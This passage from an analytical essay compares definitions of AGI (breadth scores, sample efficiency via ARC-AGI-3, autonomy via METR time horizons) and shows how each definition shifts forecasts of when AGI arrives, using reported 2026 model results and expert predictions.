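That warning applies to every total below 100, but not to 100 itself, which requires full marks in every domain. Their definition of AGI sets that requirement, while the score people quote for systems that fall short of it is an average, and the two can give very different forecasts. Between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5, about 29 months apart, the total rose by 30 points. A straight line through those two scores reaches 100 around the start of 2029. But the scores for long-term memory storage, retrieval and speed didn't improve at all, so applying the same method to each domain gives no date. Two models are far too few to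 establish a trend, but the example shows how an average can hide a lack of progress in a domain.

Full marks also require some abilities that have little to do with most jobs. GPT-5 scored zero on keeping a musical beat and on reaction time. A system could in principle do every desk job and still fall short of AGI on this definition because it couldn't keep a beat. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this because they set out to measure human-like cognition rather than economic value. They use a separate term, Replacement AI, for a milestone close to HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys.

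Whether a system may use workarounds also affects its score. Developers often make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by giving it a great deal of text to read at once, and for unreliable recall by letting it search. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and argue that relying on long inputs fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, however, Brockman considers it a detail whether a model stores memories in its parameters or writes notes to itself. He says notes have worked far better than anyone had reason to expect.

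If a definition concerns what a system can do, Brockman seems right that the mechanism shouldn't matter. People can then test the disputed point, which is whether a system with notes remembers what it needs after several weeks of work. If AGI requires human-level ability in every domain, the result could change its forecast date more than any further progress in mathematics.

### Three rules for the same scores

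Suppose researchers test a system in January 2027, and a score of 100 in each domain is the level of a well-educated adult. The system scores 160 in mathematics, 150 in knowledge, 140 in reading and writing, 120 in reasoning, 110 in hearing, 105 in working memory, 102 in speed and 100 in memory retrieval, but 90 in vision and 20 in long-term memory storage. Suppose also that its vision score rises by 5 points a year, its memory storage score rises by 10 points a year, and no score falls.

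| Rule | Result in January 2027 | Date met |
|---|---|---|
| The average is at least 100 | Pass, with an average of about 110 | 2027 or earlier |
| At least 90% of domains reach 100 | Fail, with eight out of ten | 2029 |
| Every domain reaches 100 | Fail, with a minimum of 20 | 2035 |

These three dates come from the same test results and the same expectations about progress. The system passes the average rule only because its superhuman mathematics offsets its poor memory. If each domain's score is capped at 100, as in the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues, the average drops to 91 and doesn't reach 100 until 2035, the same year as under the every-domain rule. If the threshold were 90 instead, the system would pass immediately.

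Under the every-domain rule, only memory storage matters for the date. Mathematics could improve ten times faster and the date would still be 2035. If memory improved by 20 points a year instead of 10, the date would move to 2031. If someone solved the memory problem in 2027, vision would become the slowest domain and the date would be 2029. If memory never improved, the system would never qualify. Forecasters who use such a rule therefore have to predict which ability will reach human level last and when, and a chart of average benchmark scores won't help them much.

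The expert panel's definition of AGI requires a system to be able to do at least 90% of the tasks in every occupation. Suppose that remembering past clients is essential for 8% of a translator's tasks and 30% of a social worker's. A system with no long-term memory could meet the threshold for translators but not for social workers, so it wouldn't be AGI. If the definition instead required 90% of all tasks in the economy, social work would be too small a share of the total to delay the date when AGI is reached.

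### Minimal AGI and full AGI

Legg now forecasts a much more modest milestone than universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes a scale he set out in an interview. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later. In November 2026, according to the news site Digg, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

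Minimal AGI requires a low level of skill, but across a broad range of abilities. Under a strict reading, a system that proves theorems but can't remember what a colleague told it last week doesn't qualify, because most people can remember such things. Full AGI is measured against the best people rather than typical ones, much as TED-AI is. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, Legg's forecast would put full AGI between late 2030 and late 2033.

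Legg's forecast is three to six years later if the standard is the best people rather than a typical person. The expert panel's standard, a 90th-percentile professional, lies between the two, so on Legg's timetable a system would meet it by the early 2030s. The panel's median forecast is 2050, probably more because its members expect slower progress than because of its conditions on cost, sale and a vote.

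### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch briefing, Brockman told journalists that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to judge whether Astra qualified (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). In the Stratechery interview, recorded before the announcement, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". Taken literally, that is a claim about other people's definitions, so checking it would require a survey.

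Three days after the release, Jensen Huang posted that AGI had arrived. Huang didn't define AGI in the September post, and neither did Brockman in his remarks. Huang mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims for generative AI, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang had made the same claim in March, but with a definition. Fortune (2026) reports that the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when AI would be able to start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang thought it already could, and added that Fridman hadn't said the company had to stay that valuable. This definition is clear but covers few abilities, since a business can succeed without most of what people can do.

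Forecasts have the same problem. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicted AGI in 2027, also without defining it. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade this a year later. Benaich grades each year's predictions the following autumn, under a rule that a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them. By that rule, two of the previous ten predictions were correct, five were partly correct and three were wrong. The rule can't be applied to "AGI 2027" because that prediction has no conditions.

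The AGI Society, a research body with its own conference and journal, responded to the September claims by comparing Astra's results with tests researchers had proposed. Several of the older tests require a body. In the Wozniak Coffee Test, for example, a machine has to go into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. The Nilsson Employment Test requires a machine to do the jobs people do for a living. The comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass as human in conversation, and for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers can't explain.

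The published results for Astra range from 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 41.4% on AutomationBench, with 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs. This spread isn't enough to show that Astra's abilities are uneven by human standards, because the scores have no common human baseline. A score of 41% could be better than any person's on a very hard test, or worse than a beginner's on an easy one. Averaging the scores therefore can't show whether Astra is AGI, and the lowest score doesn't necessarily identify its weakest ability.

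The AGI Society also asks which system the evidence is about. The Navier–Stokes solution that OpenAI published that September came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and OpenAI then used Astra to put the proof into a form a computer could check. The solution is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found it. If a definition allows abilities to be pooled across systems, a company could meet it with a collection of specialized systems even if none of them is general.

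### The Marcus-Brundage tasks

After Huang's post, Marcus turned to a list of ten tasks from an earlier bet. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* gives the terms, which he agreed in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, and both agreed that this would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

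| Human comparator | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and discuss it; do the same for a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines for a non-expert |
| The very best people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

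The terms specify many of the conditions that Huang and Brockman left open. No task involves physical work. Developers may adapt a system to a task to some extent, but they can't use ten completely separate systems. Each task must be feasible with modest resources, for example a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A panel of judges decides, and may count a task as feasible even if nobody has built a system to do it.

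Allowing two failures makes the target much easier. If each task had an 80% chance of success and the tasks were independent, AI would have about a 68% chance of doing at least eight but only an 11% chance of doing all ten. As with the Metaculus tests, the tasks aren't independent, which narrows the difference.

The list contains only six tasks at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so reaching eight requires at least two of the four hardest. Brundage would therefore lose the bet even if AI matched typical professionals at everything. Checking proofs looks like the most achievable of the four after Astra's work on Navier–Stokes, although the amended terms require success on all 20 papers. AI would still have to write a prize-quality book or screenplay, or make a paradigm-shifting discovery, with little or no human involvement.

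Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* makes this its main complaint, arguing that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI and that critics keep raising the bar. It also notes that Marcus had helped to write another definition of AGI before falling back on the bet. That definition, the framework by Hendrycks and colleagues, compares AI with a well-educated adult rather than a Nobel laureate. The complaint about the bar is fair, but it doesn't show that Astra meets the framework's lower one. GPT-5 scored only 57 out of 100 on that framework, and Huang offered no score for Astra.

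Reports differ on how many of the ten tasks AI can now do. A forum thread, *On Progress Toward AGI*, quotes Marcus as saying at Astra's launch that he knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of them. An online summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived*, says Marcus credited Astra with one or two. Both counts are well short of eight, but they come from one of the parties, and the judges need not make their own count until after the end of 2027.

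### Has AGI arrived?

Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas bases his case that AGI has arrived on breadth. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while a language model can attempt anything someone can put into words, including tasks its developers never trained it to do. Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it can then take on all other tasks. In people, brain damage can destroy language but leave mathematics and chess intact. Agüera y Arcas argues that language models have no such division, and that they can use other software where they are weak.

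This is a good argument that language models are general, but it sets almost no minimum level of performance. A model can attempt a task without doing it as well as a person. In the DeepMind framework, the claim means that Emerging AGI has arrived, which Morris and colleagues had already accepted in 2023. Forrester's "barely competent" is a stronger claim. It gets some support from OpenAI's demonstrations, in which Astra used professional software to lay out a circuit board, format a contract and draft a tax return.

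Critics object to treating such successes as representative of all other tasks. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who claim AGI confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because AGI is meant to be general. Astra almost completely solved ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games, in one set-up, but ARC Prize said that it was not calling the model AGI.

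Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, had been using Astra and told Musser that it only did faster what Goertzel could do alone. Goertzel meant this as a reservation, since the model seemed to lack a creative spark. But doing what an expert can do, in less time, is roughly what many definitions of AGI require. The important question is how much of Goertzel's work Astra can do, and one person's impression can't settle that.

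On the public evidence, AGI has arrived if the term requires only breadth, but not if a system must match the best people at everything. The dispute is over definitions in between, which require AI to match a well-educated adult or an ordinary professional in every domain. Settling it would take a full set of scores for Astra, including long-term memory. Some risks don't depend on the answer. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI capable of sophisticated cyberattacks as a separate milestone that could come before AGI, and OpenAI had already rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity when it released the model.

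## Sample efficiency: how quickly a system learns something new

Definitions based on breadth count every skill a system shows in a test, however it learned the skill. A system that needed a million practice games to match a person who needed fifty would get the same score as the person. Some researchers think these definitions leave out the most important part of intelligence. They define AGI by sample efficiency, which is how little experience or data a system needs to learn a new skill.

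François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, gave a detailed argument for this view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it very well must have learned it, and their skill is good evidence of a general ability to learn. A chess program's skill isn't, because its developers may have built in expert knowledge or given it almost unlimited practice. Chollet says that developers can "buy" skill in this way. On his account, the intelligence was in the researchers who produced the program, which would also explain why people tend to stop saying a task requires intelligence once a machine can do it.

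### How the formula works

For each task, a system's intelligence in Chollet's definition is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

The full formula averages this over many tasks, giving more weight to the ones people value. It also gives less credit to a system that learns a task only some of the time. Chollet measures the last three quantities against the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough:

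- **Prior knowledge** is the share of that program's information that the system has before it starts learning the task.
- **Experience** is the relevant new information that the system receives while learning. A slow learner that needs to see the same thing ten times has all ten counted, while a fast learner has only the first counted.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the solution that is still missing, given what the system started with and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in practice. If that program also passes the final test, the difficulty is zero and the task earns no credit.

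Suppose two systems reach the same skill. The first has prior knowledge of 0.1, experience of 0.2 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, so its score is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second has seen many similar tasks, so its prior knowledge is 0.7, its experience is 0.1 and its generalisation difficulty is only 0.1. Its score is 0.1 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.125. Under a breadth definition, the two would be equal, but by this measure the first is 16 times as intelligent.

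A vast training set therefore counts against a system twice, because it adds to the system's prior knowledge and makes the new task more like what the system has already seen. Under a breadth definition, the same data can only help, because it adds skills. The penalty applies only to information relevant to the new task, so training on cookbooks barely lowers a language model's score for learning a board game.

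Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula or Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence exactly, because both depend on finding the shortest programs. For practical comparisons, Chollet recommends choosing tasks that both people and machines can learn, fixing a level of skill, and measuring how much experience each needs to reach it. The tasks should assume only knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as the fact that hidden objects still exist and that some things pursue goals.

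Chollet doesn't claim that this is the only valid definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue about the paper, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. For many purposes, it also doesn't matter how a system learned. Someone who only wants a correct tax return has no reason to care how many returns the system studied, and Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure when the only goal is to perform a fixed task.

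How much sample efficiency a definition requires can change a forecast by years. Suppose that AI already does a job well but needs 1,024 times as much practice as a person to learn a new one, and that this ratio halves every six months. AI would already meet a definition that ignores sample efficiency. It would take two and a half years to meet one that allows 32 times as much practice as a person needs, and five years to meet one that requires human efficiency.

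### From coloured grids to unfamiliar games

Chollet's paper came with a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores stayed below 20% until 2024. They then rose quickly, partly because of models that reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder rules, and people take about five minutes to solve each puzzle instead of 30 seconds. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

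Developers eventually found a way to improve models' skill at these puzzles through extensive training too. A model can generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that a program confirms. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, concludes that leading models had such training, whether or not their developers intended it. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3, which used the puzzles' own code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although the prompt did not mention it.

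ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few controls. An AI is told only that it is playing a game and should win, so it has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers, familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two completed.

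The score depends on how many actions a player takes, and thinking between actions doesn't count. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions people need by the number the AI takes, then squares the result. If people need 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more because a player can sometimes pass the first level by luck.

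The human baseline is roughly the median among people who completed the level. It is a harder standard than the typical tester's performance because it leaves out everyone who failed. OpenAI estimated in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, a later model. By September, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 30.2% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%.

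### Which of Astra's scores fits the definition

Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after every action. The model keeps a record of its moves and any notes it wrote, but the oldest entries disappear as the record grows. The other harness keeps the private reasoning and condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI had found in July that these two changes nearly tripled an earlier model's score.

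| Model and games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with its reasoning kept, used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even after it could finish the games. Instead, leading models tend either to fail to work out the rules or, once they have, to be about as efficient as a person. This progress comes in jumps, so it is hard to forecast by assuming a steady halving, as in the example above.

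The 99.9% result better matches Chollet's definition. The formula applies to a system whose internal state changes with each piece of feedback, so a test with a harness that erases part of that state measures a different system. The human testers also remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. ARC Prize originally objected to special harnesses because people could build knowledge of the games into them. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another. This objection doesn't apply to keeping a model's reasoning, because that adds no knowledge of any game.

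Astra's 62.7% is more useful than its 99.9% for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement. ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness. That is reasonable, but the foundation's own definition of AGI, the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, doesn't require it. If "a human" means the average tester, 62.7% may already be enough, since OpenAI estimated that the average tester scores 48% on the public games, and the private games are harder.

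Both scores leave out prior knowledge. A model that had practised on a million similar games during training would need few actions in a new one. Chollet's formula would count that practice against it, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only what happens during the test. The foundation limits the problem by keeping the test games secret and making them unlike the public ones. Chollet still expected targeted training to matter. According to a reply to intenex on the forum Hacker News, he predicted in February that AI would master the test in about a year and that scores would climb fast if big companies aimed at it. It took about seven months. The action counts can't show how much of Astra's efficiency came from practice on similar games.

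Astra learned from fewer actions than people did, but it cost much more. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. On this test, Astra would therefore fail a cost limit of five times human labour, like the one in the expert panel's definition of AGI.

ARC Prize warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and repeated the warning for Astra. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) says the main open question is how robust Astra's ability to model an unfamiliar world is outside such games. Although the definition is based on learning, the words "any skill a human can" mean that it also requires breadth. Astra has shown human-level efficiency on one family of short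 games, but someone would have to repeat the comparison for languages, crafts and professions to determine whether it meets the definition.

### Learning on the job

A typical attempt at one of these games lasted under ten minutes, whereas an employee keeps learning for years. Continual learning is a system's ability to keep improving from experience after its developers have finished training it. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy* that learning was "almost a defining feature" of AGI and that nobody had yet solved continual learning. He thought AGI probably needed one or two more big breakthroughs, and that continual learning might be one of them.

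Hassabis wants experience to change the model itself, whereas Brockman would accept written notes. Astra's results support Brockman's view on short tasks, because keeping its earlier reasoning was enough to bring it to human efficiency without any change to the model. But success in a ten-minute game doesn't show whether the same method would work in the third year of a job.

Hassabis's forecast changed considerably during 2026. The January figure comes from Kantrowitz, and the others come from a Chinese news report by 澎湃新闻, *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

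| 2026 | Forecast for AGI | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| January | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| April | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| June | Three to five years, give or take one | 2029–2031 |
| October | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

In nine months, the middle of Hassabis's forecast range moved more than four years earlier, from mid-2033 to spring 2029. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that outlets disagree about some of the earlier figures. Astra can't account for the whole change, because Hassabis had already shortened the forecast by June and OpenAI didn't release Astra until September. The Chinese report gives progress at Isomorphic Labs, Hassabis's drug-discovery company, as one reason for the October figure, but doesn't mention a breakthrough in continual learning.

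Part of the change may also come from the definition. In January, Hassabis wanted AGI to include physical intelligence and said robots were still far from the ability of elite athletes. Reports of the October forecast mention only cognitive abilities. If Hassabis no longer requires physical abilities, AGI could come years sooner without faster progress.

Chollet's forecast also moved, in this case because of the test results. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet said after Astra's release that progress was twice as fast as expected, and brought the AGI forecast forward. Doubling the expected pace of everything AGI requires would cut a six-year wait to three. The right adjustment is probably smaller, because a result on short games is weak evidence of how fast other abilities are improving.

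### The 1911 test

Hassabis has also proposed testing for AGI by training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that a system able to do this would be AGI. The idea grew out of an older complaint. In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he said that AI could play Go at a world-champion level, but asked whether it could have invented the game.

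The cut-off date deals with one of Chollet's worries, since a system can't repeat a theory that nobody had published, but it doesn't limit how much the system reads. A machine could pass after studying every surviving book from before 1912, far more than Einstein ever read, so the test measures how far a system can go beyond existing knowledge rather than how efficiently it learns. Its standard is also far higher than that of ARC-AGI-3, which compares AI with members of the public, almost none of whom could have discovered general relativity. An AI might fail the 1911 test even if it could learn any ordinary job in a week, or it might pass and still be slow to learn a job.

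Today's leading models can't take the 1911 test because their training text covers relativity. The test requires a model trained only on old text, which is hard to build. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a first attempt, a language model trained on text meant to date from before 1931. The model still knew that Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933, according to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* (2026), so later knowledge had leaked into the training text. A single leaked physics textbook would invalidate a pass on the 1911 test.

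There is also too little old text. The team hopes to collect more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026), that would be enough for a model about as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. A cut-off of 1911 would leave less text. A system could therefore fail the test because it had too little to read, rather than because its method of learning was too weak. Hassabis's forecast of two to three years is for AGI itself, and it could come true even if nobody runs the test.

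### Learning speed and safety thresholds

Company safety policies appear to use only particular dangerous capabilities as triggers, not learning speed. This works well for a model that stays the same after release, because a test before release covers what the model can do later.

A system that learned on the job would weaken that guarantee. If a model were released with a quarter of the ability that triggers extra safeguards, and experience doubled that ability every three months, it would reach the threshold in six months without the company training or releasing anything new. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data would also offer less protection, because a fast learner could pick up the essentials from a few documents that a user supplied.

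Learning speed would make a poor trigger by itself, because it doesn't indicate what a system will learn, and quick learning is much of what makes an assistant useful. It would be a better guide to how often companies should repeat their tests. In the example, a company that tested the system once a year could detect the crossing six months late, while one that tested every three months would detect it within three months.

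## Autonomy: how long a task AI can finish alone, and how reliably

Some definitions of advanced AI require a minimum level of autonomy, meaning how much work a system can complete without help, because a system could learn a short game as fast as a person and still fail to finish a month-long project. The best-known measure of autonomy is the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task.

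### How METR measures it

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and a statistical reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. The version from January 2026 has 228 tasks, ranging from looking up a fact to many hours of programming.
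2. Skilled contractors attempt each task, typically about four times in all. METR averages the times of the successful attempts, using a geometric mean so that one very slow attempt doesn't distort the result. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid human time and uses an expert's figure.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times without help.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

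The curve is a logistic one:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, α reflects the agent's ability, and β is how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the horizon is the value of t at which log₂(t) = α/β.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task rather than the time an AI spends on it, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could split them up. A typical long task is debugging a complex system where each fix exposes a new problem.

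### What a higher success rate costs

At 80% success, the left side of the formula is ln(4), or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/β doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, reports that METR put its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. The two horizons differ by about 2.5 doublings, so β is about 0.56. With this value, the curve also gives horizons for success rates that METR doesn't report. The last two columns below show how much later AI would reach a task of any length if a definition required a given success rate instead of 50%.

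| Success rate | GPT-5's horizon | Delay if horizons double every four months | Delay if they double every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | None | None |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 10 months | 17 months |
| 90% | About 9 minutes | 16 months | 27 months |
| 99% | About 30 seconds | 33 months | 57 months |

The bottom two rows are extrapolations. METR says measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the result. It expects horizons at high success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two trends are so alike.

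A model with a 50% success rate can succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who ran the model several times on each task and kept the best answer would gain only on the tasks with mixed results.

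### The latest horizons and their pace

GPT-2, released in 2019, could do tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. By February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take a person about 12 hours, with a 50% success rate. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, meaning an estimated 80% success rate on tasks that take a person that long. If its success rate fell as steeply with task length as GPT-5's, its 50% horizon would be about 17 hours.

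At that point the test was running out of hard tasks. METR published the Mythos result with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. After METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed people on just five of them. In June, METR (2026) ran the next model, Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's ability.

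The doubling time of the 50% horizon depends on where the trend line starts. It is 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 (METR's margin of error is 107 to 161) and 89 days from 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay from early 2026, argued that the fastest pace was temporary. It said developers were rapidly increasing reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, and that growth would slow once this took up a sizeable share of their computing budgets.

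These doubling times are more robust than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the pace changed by less than 10% however it treated uncertainty about human completion times. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. At four months per doubling, that would shift the date AI reaches any given threshold by about five months. Counting the people who failed a task, whom METR leaves out of its averages, raises the horizons by 28–47%.

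But the same proportional increase in task length may not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI and found that difficulty barely rose between two minutes and 30 minutes of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was at the start of this easier range in 2023, so some of the fast growth since then probably came from models moving through it. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

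The collection also had few tasks in the range that mattered most. *How to game the METR plot*, another essay, points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and that only 14 tasks fell in that range at the time. The task topics were public, so a company could raise its result by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to.

### How much later a longer task comes

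Suppose a definition of advanced AI requires 80% success on tasks of a certain length. To estimate when AI will meet it, we start from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours in May 2026 and apply the delay formula. We count a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Bar at 80% success | Doublings needed | Doubling every three months | Every four months | Every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
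| Eight hours | 1.4 | 4 months (September 2026) | 5 months (October 2026) | 10 months (early 2027) |
| A working month | 5.8 | 17 months (October 2027) | 23 months (April 2028) | 40 months (September 2029) |
| A working year | 9.3 | 28 months (September 2028) | 37 months (June 2029) | 65 months (October 2031) |

If the length of task AI can finish doubles every four months, raising the bar from an eight-hour working day to a working year delays the forecast date by 32 months. If doubling takes seven months instead, the working-year date moves back another 28 months, but the working-day date moves back only four. People who disagree about the pace will therefore disagree much more about when AI will reach high bars than low ones.

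All these dates assume that the trend continues for task lengths nobody has yet measured well. Timing people on month-long tasks would require paying several skilled engineers for a month each to get one data point, and some of them would fail.

### Forecasts of the eight-hour mark

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would reach 80% success on software tasks of eight hours or more, and how long the 80% horizon would be at the end of 2026. It also asked superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and members of the public. The last column below shows the doubling time implied by each group's two answers, assuming AI reaches the eight-hour mark in the middle of the forecast year.

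| Group | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Eight hours reached | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | About 3 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | About 15 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | Over 7 years |

The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so the experts' forecast for 2026 implied that it would double in about seven months. At that rate it would reach eight hours in 2027, but their date for eight hours implies that progress would become about five times slower after 2026. Some may have expected a plateau or doubted that such long tasks could be measured. But the two forecasts are medians of separate answers, and many experts probably never compared them.

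On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. That beat the public's forecast for December and nearly matched the other two. Todd dates the achievement to April, so a model with that horizon already existed while people were answering. Todd forecast six hours by the end of 2026, with a range of about five to nine, and in October that still seemed on track.

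Forecasts of the 50% horizon had the same problem. Early in 2026, when the best model's horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who edits the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence, predicted that it would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance of being between 15 and 40. Soon afterwards, METR published its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after the previous leader, and Cotra wrote that she had underestimated AI capabilities again.

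Seven months after the Mythos result, a four-month doubling time would put the 80% horizon at about ten hours, and a seven-month doubling time would put it at about six. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts models' scores on an index of many benchmarks into METR-style horizons and gives a much higher estimate of 26.7 hours by 1 September, which would be three doublings in four months. In September, METR (2026) judged the newest model, Mythos 5.2, to be a "substantial step" above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. AI has probably now passed the eight-hour mark on clean software tasks, about three years before the expert median, but the index-based estimate is too indirect to show how far past eight hours it is.

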